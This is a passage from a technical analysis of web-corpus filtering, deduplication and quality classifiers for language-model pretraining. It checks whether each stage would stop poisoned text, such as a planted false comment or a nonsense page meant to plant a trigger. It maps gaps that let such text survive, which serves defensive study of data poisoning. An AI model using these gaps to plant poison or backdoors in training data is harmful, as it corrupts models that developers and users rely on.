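Corpus builders have often reused cut-offs from earlier corpora with little new testing. Penedo and colleagues showed that their first group of filters helped, but that group combined the blocklist, the language filter and the MassiveWeb rules, so the gain doesn't show that each inherited cut-off was well chosen. They did revisit the limit on duplicated lines, lowering it from MassiveWeb's 20% to 10%.

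The same rules can also remove very different amounts of text from different corpora. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) applied both older rule sets to Portuguese web pages. The MassiveWeb rules removed about 20% of documents. The C4 rules removed about 43%, even without the rule on line endings and two others that edit documents. The C4 figure is far higher than the 7% in FineWeb, but the two aren't directly comparable because Almeida and colleagues counted documents, while Penedo and colleagues counted tokens in text that had already passed the MassiveWeb rules.

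### RedPajama-V2's quality signals

RedPajama-V2 provides quality signals, measurements that let users set their own cut-offs. The signals draw on CCNet, C4, DeepMind's rules, RefinedWeb and other sources. For example, if a signal records that duplicated lines contain 15% of a document's characters, a developer using MassiveWeb's 20% limit would keep the document, while one using FineWeb's 10% limit would drop it.

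Sharing signals links corpora less closely than sharing a filtered dataset. Two developers can start from the same RedPajama-V2 files and keep different pages by choosing different signals or cut-offs. But many may copy the familiar thresholds, as Inria did when it applied FineWeb's rules to the French text for Gaperon.

New cut-offs also can't add information that the signals lack. If a true page and a false page match on every signal, such as word count and share of duplicated lines, any combination of cut-offs will treat them alike.

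### A false page and a garbled page

Suppose two pages reach FineWeb's filters. The first is a 600-word article on pruning apple trees, with a title and nine paragraphs. One sentence falsely claims that a certain brand of wound paint cures canker, a bark disease. The second makes the same claim among 40 lines of brand names, part numbers and repeated slogans. The figures below are invented, but the numerical cut-offs are FineWeb's.

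| Test | Fluent page | Garbled page |
|---|---|---|
| Address is not on the blocklist | Passes | Passes |
| English score is at least 0.65 | 0.97: passes | 0.50: fails |
| Length and mean word length are normal | Passes | Might pass |
| Symbols are rare | Passes | Probably fails |
| Stop words are present | Passes | Might fail |
| No curly bracket or placeholder text | Passes | Passes |
| More than 12% of lines end with punctuation | 90%: passes | 5%: fails |
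| Duplicated lines hold under 10% of characters | 0%: passes | 25%: fails |
| Under 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters | 10%: passes | 75%: fails |

Failing one test is enough to remove a page. The garbled page fails at least four, while the fluent page passes them all. Changing "cures" to "does not cure" would make the article accurate without changing any result in the table.

The rules give some protection against crude poison. Some attacks try to make a model respond with nonsense to a certain phrase, and a page that consists mostly of nonsense strings is likely to fail at least one test. The protection is weaker when the nonsense looks like prose, as with the tarpit page that reached FineWeb, or when the planted text is only a small part of the page. A 40-word comment under the 600-word article would make up about 6% of the words, so the article would largely determine whether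 the page passes.

Filters can reject fluent poisoned text for reasons unrelated to its claims. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, FineWeb's pipeline rejected most of the prose from Poison Fountain, although it was fluent. No step in the pipeline checks facts, so the rejections must have had another cause, such as layout, language score or duplication. The pipeline would have been just as likely to reject an accurate page with the same features.

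### The cost of inherited thresholds

Rules that select for tidy prose can also reject valuable text that doesn't look like prose. Reflection, the developer of Beam, applied the MassiveWeb rules, at their standard thresholds, to the technical web text it had already selected for training. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of the science, code and mathematics collections. This came to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in Beam's pretraining mixture, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

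Reflection gives no breakdown by rule, but the rules probably flag code and formulas because they have many symbols, short lines and few stop words, and because code often repeats itself. The percentages cover only text that Reflection had chosen to keep, so they don't measure the share of all technical pages that the rules would remove. Reflection's extractor also preserves formulas and code that other extractors often damage or drop, so the same rules might remove less from the output of those extractors.

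To choose its own rules for each kind of text, Reflection had a language model score thousands of sample documents from 0 to 4, then judged possible rules by their efficiency:

efficiency = (q_kept − q_all) / r

Here q_all is the average score before filtering, q_kept is the average score of the text that remains, and r is the fraction of tokens removed. A rule that removes 20% of the tokens and raises the average from 2.0 to 2.3 has an efficiency of 1.5. Removing documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Reflection's staff inspected what the leading rules would remove, chose one rule, applied it and repeated the search on the remaining text.

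The resulting rules removed 15.4% of the science text, 17.9% of the code, 45.1% of the mathematics and 68.3% of the general English.

A developer who wants a model to be good at programming or mathematics therefore has a strong reason to abandon the inherited thresholds. Beam's filters will admit many technical pages that FineWeb's would reject, including any planted ones. The difference may matter less for ordinary prose. Reflection chose its rules by their effect on a quality score, using properties such as document length and mean word length, so the pruning article could well pass both sets of filters.

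## Deduplication

The rules test each document on its own, while deduplication compares documents with one another. It could therefore catch an attacker who posts the same text in many places, but not a planted text that appears only once. Removing copies of other pages even raises a unique page's share of the corpus. The developers of Dolma 3 cut their web text from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, so the share of any page that had no copies rose fourfold. (The number of planted documents seems to matter more than their share, so this may make little difference.)

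Developers deduplicate because the web is full of mirrors, aggregators and pages built from the same template. Penedo and colleagues cite earlier research linking deduplication to better models and less memorization of training text.

### Exact copies

The simplest method uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size. Identical texts always give the same number, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the number. A developer computes this number for every document and keeps one document for each number.

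*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on the models trained on Dolma 3, reports that exact hashing across 104 Common Crawl snapshots removed about two thirds of the documents that had passed the filtering rules. Reflection hashed the extracted text of 245 billion web pages for Beam and had 97 billion documents left, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

Exact hashing misses a copied article if the second site adds its own footer, so most pipelines also look for near-copies.

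### MinHash

MinHash is the usual method for finding near-copies. *LSHBloom* (2024), which proposes a way to find them using less memory, lists OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's Llama 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash. Developers of closed and open models therefore share at least the general technique.

MinHash first breaks each document into overlapping word sequences, usually five words long. An 800-word page has 796 of them. The similarity of two documents, called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of different sequences that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either:

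s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of sequences in the two documents. Identical documents have a similarity of 1, and documents with no sequence in common have a similarity of 0.

A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare directly. MinHash instead applies a hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Every sequence that appears in either of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents get the same minimum exactly when that sequence is in both, which happens with probability s, the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. A developer repeats this with many hash functions to get a short list of minimums that represents the whole document.

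The developer then divides this list into b bands of r numbers each. Two documents match if all r numbers agree in at least one band. The probability that all the numbers in one band agree is s^r, so the probability that no band agrees is (1 − s^r)^b. The probability of a match is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions for FineWeb, in 14 bands of 8. (The DCLM paper lists 14 bands of 9, but FineWeb's documentation gives 8.) If two documents have a similarity of 0.75, the chance that all 8 hashes in a given band match is 0.75^8, or about 0.10. The chance that none of the 14 bands match is 0.90^14, or about 0.23, so the documents have a 77% chance of matching in at least one band.

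More hash functions give a sharper cut-off but cost more to compute. The table applies the formula to three published settings.

| Similarity | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | RefinedWeb (450 bands of 20) | Dolma 3 (26 bands of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% | 67% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Over 99.99% | 99.1% |

Pipelines also differ in what they do with a match. FineWeb's pipeline groups documents connected by a chain of matches, so if A matches C and C matches B, all three belong to one cluster even if A and B don't match. It then keeps one document from the cluster at random. Dolma 3's pipeline builds similar clusters but checks the documents' similarity again before removing anything, and keeps the most recently crawled copy. Beam's pipeline compares most candidate pairs by edit distance, the number of insertions,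 deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It keeps the copy that comes from the preferred source or has the higher quality rating.

### One comment on two pages

Suppose the page on pruning apple trees and a page on bicycle repair have 800 words each, including the same 37-word comment. The comment contains 33 five-word sequences. If the pages have nothing else in common and no sequence repeats within a page, the calculation is:

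s = 33 / (796 + 796 − 33) = 33 / 1,559 ≈ 0.02

With FineWeb's settings, the probability that MinHash matches the article on apple trees with the article on bicycles is less than one in a trillion, so both stay in the corpus with the comment. This is the correct result for MinHash, because neither article is a copy of the other.

Much longer repeated passages get through for the same reason. If two otherwise unrelated pages of equal length share half their text, their similarity is about 0.33, and FineWeb's settings match them about 0.2% of the time. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that document-level deduplication did not change how many planted comments survived.

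A different measure would find the comment easily. Before training Beam, Reflection searched its data for leaked test questions, which may be a few lines inside a very long page. It measured containment, the fraction of the question's own sequences that appear in the page:

containment = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Here A is the short text and B is the page, so the page's length doesn't lower the result. The comment would have a containment of 1 in both pages, even though the pages' similarity is 0.02. Reflection used sequences of 13 tokens and removed any training document that contained at least 30% of a test item's sequences. The test questions were already known, but a developer can't search this way for a planted comment that nobody has identified yet.

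### Paragraphs and repeated passages

Some pipelines search for repeated passages without a predefined list of them. The DCLM-Baseline pipeline uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of items the program has already seen. The filter never misses an item that is in the record, but it sometimes flags a new item as a repeat. Li and colleagues set the rate of these false positives at 1%.

The program goes through the documents one at a time and splits each into paragraphs at the line breaks. For each paragraph, it checks which of the overlapping 13-token sequences are already in the record. If more than 80% are, the program deletes the paragraph. Otherwise it adds the new sequences to the record. If more than 80% of the sequences in the whole document were already there, it deletes the document.

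If each word counts as one token, the 37-word comment has 25 such sequences. The program records them when it processes the apple-tree page. When it reaches the bicycle page, it finds all 25 in the record and deletes the comment, but keeps the article. This works if the comment has the same wording on both pages and forms its own paragraph after extraction.

The two pages must also be in the same shard. Developers split a large collection into shards so that they can process each one separately. Li and colleagues' leading configuration had 10 shards, so one copy of the comment could survive in each. The configuration's projected yield of 3.8 trillion tokens matches the size of DCLM-Baseline.

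The Bloom filter also ignores paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens. Li and colleagues tried a minimum of 5, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 32.5%, compared with 44.3% for a minimum of 13. The run with the higher minimum also used fewer shards. The lower minimum damaged ordinary pages, for example by deleting ingredients such as "1 stick of butter" from recipes. A pipeline that caught very short planted passages would probably do similar damage.

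Suffix arrays are another way to find repeated passages. A program joins all the documents into one long string, takes the text that starts at each position, and sorts these texts alphabetically. Texts that begin with the same words end up next to each other, so the program can find every repeated passage by comparing neighbours.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes using a suffix array after MinHash, partly to catch repeated passages that make up too little of a document for MinHash to detect. MinHash keeps one copy of a duplicated document, but RefinedWeb's substring removal deletes every copy of a repeated passage. This removes more legitimate quotations, but it would also remove every copy of a planted passage that it found.

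Substring removal also has a minimum length. Li and colleagues removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens in their comparison tests, which is roughly the length of a 37-word comment. Dolma 3's minimum is 500 bytes. The comment has about 220, so it would normally stay in unless it sat among longer repeated passages. The main text of *Olmo 3* describes keeping at least one copy of each repeated passage above that minimum, but the appendix describes removing every copy.

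Several older corpora handled copied passages more strictly than FineWeb does. C4's developers removed repeated spans of three lines, and the CCNet pipeline removes repeated paragraphs. *Dolma* (2024) reports that the first Dolma corpus also removed repeated paragraphs, with exact matching removing 18.7% of paragraphs after an earlier step had removed pages with duplicate addresses. CCNet and Dolma could therefore remove a comment copied word for word in its own paragraph, but FineWeb's MinHash step would not.

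Li and colleagues compared several methods on 76 billion tokens of web text. MinHash alone removed 18% of the tokens, the Bloom filter 26%, and suffix arrays 33%. Exact hashing, MinHash and suffix arrays together removed 41%. The Bloom filter and the three-part combination both raised the average benchmark score by 2.1 points, and the team chose the Bloom filter because it was much easier to run at scale. These two options are close substitutes for ordinary training, but they can leave quite different repeated passages in a corpus.

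### Within one snapshot or across all of them

Common Crawl often collects the same page again in later snapshots. When deciding whether to remove these repeats, FineWeb's developers initially assumed that more deduplication is always better.

Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash across all 96 snapshots. They worked from newest to oldest, removing any page that matched one they had already processed. This eliminated up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion of those tokens scored only slightly better than one trained on text without deduplication, and far below one trained on RefinedWeb.

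They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, with the same settings. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb.

To find out why, the team looked at a snapshot from 2013. The global method had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. Deduplicating the removed text on its own reduced it to 171 billion tokens. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the kept text. The team later used the kept text as the worse version in the comparison that produced FineWeb's three new rules.

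Hugging Face suggests that deduplication helps mainly by removing huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of near-identical pages. Smaller clusters may consist of good pages that stayed online for years. If a pipeline keeps one copy of such a page and one copy of a junk page that appeared once and vanished, the junk makes up a larger share of the corpus than it did before.

After deduplicating each snapshot separately, the team also tried four lighter ways of removing repeats across snapshots, and all four lowered the benchmark scores. Keeping one page per web address removed 71.5% of the tokens, and three methods based on repeated lines removed 77.8% to 85%.

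These experiments are good evidence for FineWeb's choice at the scale the team tested, but weaker evidence for it when training on the whole corpus. Penedo and colleagues simulated 100 identical snapshots with 20 trillion tokens in total. A random sample of 1 billion tokens contained almost no repeated documents, while in a sample of 1 trillion most documents appeared several times. Training on 350 billion tokens therefore involves far fewer repeats than training on all of FineWeb.

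Because FineWeb is deduplicated only within each snapshot, a page that stays online can recur in the corpus. If Common Crawl collects the apple-tree page in ten snapshots and the page passes the filters each time, FineWeb can contain ten copies of it, along with any planted comment that survived extraction. Ten copies of one page may affect a model less than ten different pages would, but they expose the model to the comment more often than a single copy would.

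Other developers have copied this choice. *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024), which describes a dataset of mathematical web pages, cites FineWeb's experiments as the reason for deduplicating within snapshots first. This step and a later comparison of neighbouring snapshots reduced 9.5 billion documents to 5.4 billion. The team then removed repeated web addresses within each year, leaving 3.9 billion documents, though the same page could still appear in different years.

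### How the releases differ

NVIDIA took the opposite approach from FineWeb because it wanted enough unique text for very long training runs. Su and colleagues removed near-duplicates across all 99 snapshots in Nemotron-CC, then removed repeated substrings within portions of each snapshot. They estimate that near-duplicates make up about 80% of DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu.

Reflection also deduplicated globally for Beam, removing near-copies within each kind of web text and then across the whole training mixture. The first step alone reduced the technical and English web text from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. Reflection accepted some wrong deletions in exchange for speed and finding more duplicates.

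The two RedPajama datasets leave more of the deduplication to their users. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024), a report on a family of open models, points out that the first version removed duplicates only within each source, so a text could appear once in the web pages and again in another source. Open-1B's two web datasets were likewise not deduplicated against each other. SlimPajama is a cleaned version of the first RedPajama dataset, made by filtering out short documents and deduplicating across sources, which removed 49.6% of the bytes.

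RedPajama-V2 includes duplicates, with labels that mark exact copies and near-copies. Weber and colleagues treat both kinds of deduplication as options in their own experiments, so users choose how much repetition to keep, as they do the cut-offs.

| Corpus | Near-copies of documents | Repeated passages | Scope | Copy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | MinHash | No separate step | Each snapshot separately | Random |
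| DCLM-Baseline | Bloom filter | Paragraphs of at least 13 tokens | Each shard separately | The first one processed |
| Dolma 3 | MinHash, then a similarity check | At least 500 bytes | Each shard separately; exact copies across all snapshots | Most recent near-copy |
| Nemotron-CC | Global fuzzy matching | Exact substrings | All snapshots for documents; an eighth of a snapshot for passages | Not given |
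| Beam | MinHash, then edit distance in most cases | No separate step reported | Within sources and across the mixture | Preferred source or higher quality |
| RedPajama-V2 | MinHash labels | No separate step | User decides | User decides |

A pipeline that deduplicates globally in one step may not do so in every step. Dolma 3's pipeline removes exact copies across the whole collection but near-copies only within each of 32 shards. If documents are assigned to shards at random, two near-copies have about a 3% chance of landing in the same shard, and up to 32 versions of a widely copied article could remain.

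### What happens when a site removes the comment

The scope of deduplication and the choice of which copy to keep also affect whether a website's later cleanup reaches the corpus. Suppose the planted comment comes last on the apple-tree page and a moderator deletes it after a year. The old version has 796 five-word sequences and the cleaned version has 759, all of which are also in the old version. Their similarity is 759/796, or about 0.95, so MinHash would almost certainly match them if it compared them.

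If an attacker's comment is removed from a page between two snapshots, a pipeline that compares all snapshots and keeps the newest copy would drop the version with the comment. FineWeb's pipeline doesn't compare pages across snapshots, so both versions can enter the corpus. Dolma 3's would keep the cleaned version if both were in the same shard. Keeping the newest copy works against the developer if an attacker adds a comment to an established page, because the pipeline would then keep the altered version.

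A model can train on the same text more than once even after deduplication. The Olmo 3 team removed duplicates aggressively, then repeated the documents that its quality classifier ranked highest, up to seven times. It discarded the lowest-ranked 40% in each topic. A planted passage on a well-ranked page could therefore recur in training even if the cleaned collection contained only one copy.

Two pages can count as unique documents even if they share the same 37 words, so the model can still train on those words twice. The link between duplicates and memorization suggests that this repetition matters, but the experiments behind these designs measured benchmark performance and did not test whether models memorize a passage that survives on several dissimilar pages. It is reasonable to expect that they would, at least to some extent.

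### The same claim in different words

The releases differ in how they handle copied passages, but none of the methods in the table can reliably recognize a reworded claim. Hugging Face acknowledges that even its "fuzzy" matching compares only the wording of texts. Twenty comments could make the same false claim about wound paint without having any five-word sequence in common.

Semantic deduplication compares documents by meaning, usually by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its content. Li and colleagues tested such a method as a quality filter for DCLM but chose a fastText classifier. Comparing whole documents this way would still miss a comment on an unrelated page, because the numbers would mostly represent the article.

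A method that compared individual claims could wrongly flag common knowledge as part of a campaign. Gardeners who have never met often give the same advice, so the same claim can appear on many sites without coordination.

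## Quality classifiers and what they reward

After the rules and deduplication, the apple-tree page is one of billions of reasonably tidy documents. Some developers stop there, while others also run a quality classifier. The two most reused classifiers come from FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and their criteria for a good page are quite different.

### How FineWeb-Edu's classifier works

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is a small model trained to predict the grades that Meta's Llama-3-70B gave to a sample of web pages. Using Llama to grade all of FineWeb would have cost too much.

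Penedo and colleagues drew the sample at random from a snapshot of early 2024. Llama gave each page up to five points for educational value, following a prompt in which the points add up:

1. The page has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also carries advertising.
2. It deals with education in places, though it may be superficial or badly organized.
3. It is coherent, suits teaching and introduces ideas from a school curriculum.
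4. It is highly useful up to grade-school level and has a clear, consistent style, like a textbook chapter.
5. It is outstanding, with detailed reasoning, easy prose and nothing off the subject.

The team aimed the prompt at school level so that Llama wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as research abstracts. The criteria cover a page's subject, organization and style, but not whether its statements are true.

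The small model has two parts. An embedding model with 110 million parameters converts the page into a list of numbers, e, that represents its content. A linear regression then turns the list into a score:

score = w · e + b

Here w holds a weight for each number in e, and b is a constant. Penedo and colleagues fitted the weights to 410,000 of Llama's grades and left the embedding model unchanged. On the other 50,000 pages, the small model reached an F1 score of 82% at picking out those with at least three points. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that had at least three points with the share of all such pages that the model selected.) The team counted Llama's grades as the correct answers, so the 82% measures how well the small model matches Llama, not whether Llama was right.

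The pipeline rounds each score to a whole number and keeps pages at 3 or above, so a score just over 2.5 is enough. Scoring FineWeb took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, and the filter kept about 9% of the tokens. Filtering raised the accuracy of models with 1.7 billion parameters from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects and kinds of English. Education and history made up a larger share of the filtered text, and business, entertainment and travel a smaller one. Penedo and colleagues measured the change partly by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. On scientific papers, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 23, compared with 32 for a model trained on FineWeb. On a collection of tweets in African American English, the FineWeb-Edu model had a perplexity of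 575, compared with 247 for the FineWeb model.

### How DCLM's classifier works

The DCLM team chose two collections of text as good examples and trained fastText to tell them from ordinary web pages, without having anyone grade pages. One was OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that language models wrote. The other was a set of popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The training set had about 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages that had already passed rule-based filters.

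FastText learns a list of numbers for each word and short word sequence. It averages these lists over the whole document and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the document is to belong with the good examples. Word order matters only within the short sequences. Reversing the false claim about wound paint would alter only a few of the hundreds of words and sequences being averaged, so the score would hardly change.

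To choose the good examples, the team filtered the same web text using several different sets, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each filtered version and compared the models on 22 tests. On the scale below, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

| Good examples | Share of pages kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
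| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |

The team also tried selecting pages by PageRank, which ranks a page by the links that lead to it and was the closest method in the comparison to a measure of reputation. In a smaller experiment it scored 26.1, below the 27.5 for text with no such filter, while fastText scored 30.2. These results give a developer who looks only at benchmarks no reason to consider who is responsible for a page.

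### From a score to a decision

FineWeb-Edu has a fixed threshold, so whether a page passes depends on that page alone. DCLM keeps the top 10% of the pool, so the outcome also depends on every other page in it. A page x passes if

C(s(x)) ≥ 1 − k

Here s(x) is the page's score, C(s) is the share of pages in the pool that score s or lower, and k is the share the developer wants to keep. Suppose the apple-tree page scores higher than 88% of the pool. With k at 0.10, it fails. If the developer then adds a large batch of worse pages, the same unchanged page might score higher than 91% of the pool and pass. A percentile rule also always keeps some pages, however bad the pool is.

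Two developers who run the same classifier can therefore make opposite decisions about a page. For GneissWeb, Emami Gohari and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier score with other measures, including readability, and filtered much less strictly than DCLM.

The score may also cover only part of the page. The embedding model in FineWeb-Edu's classifier has a window of 512 tokens, or about 380 English words, and Gaperon's classifier also cuts documents off at 512 tokens. Unless a developer splits long pages into pieces, later text has no effect on the score. For the 600-word article, the classifier would read only about the first 380 words, so any readers' comments under the article would not change the page's score.

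FastText has no such window, but a short comment would barely change its average. With either classifier, the score mostly describes the article.

### Restyled pages

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much the scores depend on style. They had Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-72B rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia articles. They told it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length.

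They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two that NVIDIA trained for Nemotron-CC. If the classifiers measured only a page's educational content, the two versions should have scored about the same.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, restyled | Pages that went from rejected to accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
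| NVIDIA, Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a threshold of 3. The FineWeb-Edu figure is about 7% in the paper's abstract and 6% in its results section. Either is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. FineWeb-Edu's mean score rose least, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz consider its classifier the worst of the three at keeping restyled pages from getting the highest scores. Even with a threshold of 4, about 1% of the restyled pages passed.

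One of the pages was a chatty first-person review of a chocolate and rose tea. The restyled version adds a heading and calls the reviewer "the user", but contains the same information. The score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so the review would now pass. A blog post that invites readers to reply with a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass. A classroom activity on binary code, which already scored high, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

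Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas, took 20,000 from each and scored them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The restyled pages had a higher average score in every area.

Part of this effect is intended, because Penedo and colleagues' prompt gives points for coherent, well-organized writing, and the rewriting probably made many pages more coherent. The experiment also tested only one style, so it can't separate a preference for encyclopedia prose from a preference for text written by a language model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors, which makes their percentages approximate. Still, the classifier scored a tea review as nearly teaching material after it gained a heading and lost the word "I", though those changes don't turn a review into teaching material.

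### Exam questions among ordinary pages

Godey and colleagues, who built Gaperon, tested whether quality classifiers favour leaked benchmark questions, which can inflate a model's test scores.

The Gaperon team wrote out 35 benchmark items as separate documents, each with its question, solution and any answer choices. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (difficult science questions). The team mixed these with 99,965 documents from FineWeb and ranked all 100,000 with four classifiers: DCLM's, FineWeb-Edu's, Gaperon's and an older fastText model that had filtered data for the first OLMo models.

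DCLM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked benchmark items high, though less consistently, and Gaperon's did not push them up much. To see what such a ranking does to a corpus, compare two rates:

enrichment = a / b

Here a is the share of leaked questions that pass the filter, and b is the share of all documents that pass. If a developer keeps the top 5% of documents and every leaked question is among them, the enrichment is 1/0.05, or 20. With DCLM's usual cut-off of 10%, it is 10. The filter keeps the same number of copies of each question but removes most of the other text, so in a training run with a fixed number of tokens, the question appears 20 times as often with the 5% cut-off and 10 times as often with the 10% cut-off.

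Godey and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. DCLM's good examples mostly consist of a short question, a direct answer and a little reasoning, and benchmark items have the same form. FineWeb-Edu's prompt specifies material suited to schools, a description that fits exam questions fairly well.

They also looked for signs of the effect in real training data. They found 1% of MMLU's questions word for word in the data for the first OLMo models and 24% in the data for OLMo 2, which includes text from DCLM. Some matches are coincidental, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can occur anywhere. The two datasets also differ in more than their classifiers, so the increase only weakly supports the explanation.

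Thirty-five items are a small sample, and the classifier wasn't wrong to rank them high, since a solved physics problem is useful text. The result still matters for poisoning because a strict filter can greatly increase a rare kind of document's share of a corpus if the document's form happens to match what the classifier rewards.

### Where the preferences come from

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, with three students grading each page. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's.

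That gap is probably not typical of the web, because the two researchers picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after restyling. They also used Llama 3.1, while Llama 3 graded the pages for FineWeb-Edu. If Llama scores every page too high by the same amount, it does little harm, since the developer can raise the threshold. The gap matters if Llama inflates scores more for some kinds of writing than for others, which an average can't show.

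If Llama overrates a kind of writing, the small classifier learns to overrate it too, and the error spreads to everyone who runs the classifier or trains on FineWeb-Edu. Open-1B, EngGPT2, IMU-1 and Gaperon all used one or the other. A developer who disagrees with Llama's scores can't correct them by adjusting the threshold, because that only changes where the cutoff falls in Llama's ranking.

Switching to another grader might not help much. Restyling raised the average scores of NVIDIA's two classifiers more than it raised FineWeb-Edu's. All three use the same embedding model, sample pages and scoring scale. Their preference for encyclopedia prose could come from any of these, or from habits that large language models share.

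The wording of the prompt may matter more. Gaperon's classifier also learned from a Llama model's grades, but those grades were for general quality, and the classifier showed little preference for exam questions. Godey and colleagues also used a different small model, so the prompt may not explain all of the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that two developers can use the same grader and get classifiers with somewhat different biases.

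DCLM's classifier has no grader, so Llama's ratings don't affect it. But it still depends on language models, which wrote its OpenHermes examples and most of the good examples for IBM's own classifier. Classifiers trained this way may favour prose that resembles a language model's output, whoever posts it and for whatever purpose. This is a guess based on how the developers trained them, and none of these studies tested it separately.

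### Finding good text or removing bad text

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that quality classifiers mostly do not work by finding web pages that resemble a small set of excellent ones, although developers often describe them that way.

Their argument starts from what an ideal classifier of DCLM's type computes. If it has learned from equal numbers of good examples and ordinary web pages, it gives a page x the score

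s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good(x) is how probable the page is among the good examples, and p_web(x) is how probable it is in ordinary web text, so the ranking depends on the ratio of p_good to p_web. Suppose page A has a p_good of 4 and a p_web of 2 (in arbitrary units), and page B has a p_good of 2 and a p_web of 0.2. Page A is more typical of the good examples, but it scores 0.67 while page B scores 0.91, because pages like B are much rarer in ordinary web text. A page can therefore rank high because it is unlike most of the web, even if it is not especially close to the good examples.

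Nait Saada and colleagues then trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections from RedPajama-V2, using several sets of good examples, including the OpenHermes and ELI5 mixture. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, the simpler part of ARC. But for every set except ARC-Easy itself, the models got better at predicting the good examples at first and then got worse. This suggests that, for those sets, stricter filtering did not improve accuracy by finding text like the good examples. With two of the sets, the strictest filtering left the model worse at predicting the good examples than if it had trained on unfiltered text.

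Another experiment compared training on filtered text with training directly on the classifier's good examples. There are normally too few good examples to train a language model on, so the team used a small set to select the top 20% of the web text and treated that selection as a new, larger set of good examples. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1% on the benchmark. The team then used the same set to train a new classifier and kept the top 1% of the web text. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%, so the filtered text was better training data than the examples used to train the classifier.

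They also tested whether the scores track quality in a stricter sense. When they damaged documents by shuffling the words, models trained on less damaged text often predicted the damaged text better than models trained on the damaged text itself, because cleaner data was easier to learn from. The classifier's ranking showed no such pattern. They conclude that the classifier measures something close to similarity of style or subject, and that filtering is most useful for removing bad text at scale.

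These experiments used the team's own simple classifiers and fairly small models, not the released DCLM or FineWeb-Edu classifiers. The formula also fits DCLM's method better than FineWeb-Edu's, which predicts a grade instead of separating two groups of text. Still, the account explains the exam-question result fairly well. Solved problems are common in DCLM's good examples and rare among ordinary pages, so their ratio is high.

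A classifier might help against poisoning when a planted page is made of slogans and keywords, because such a page looks like the junk that fills much of the web and will score low. A false article with the same style and subject as an accurate one will have almost the same p_good and p_web as the accurate one, and so almost the same score.

### Reliable and unreliable news

In an older study, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) directly compared quality scores with factual reliability. They rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter, a predecessor of DCLM's classifier, is a simple model that uses word sequences to separate books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages of Common Crawl.

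They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that pass any cut-off differ by at most about two percentage points. Some overlap was inevitable because the ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes true stories. But a filter that was at all sensitive to reliability should have shown a larger gap.

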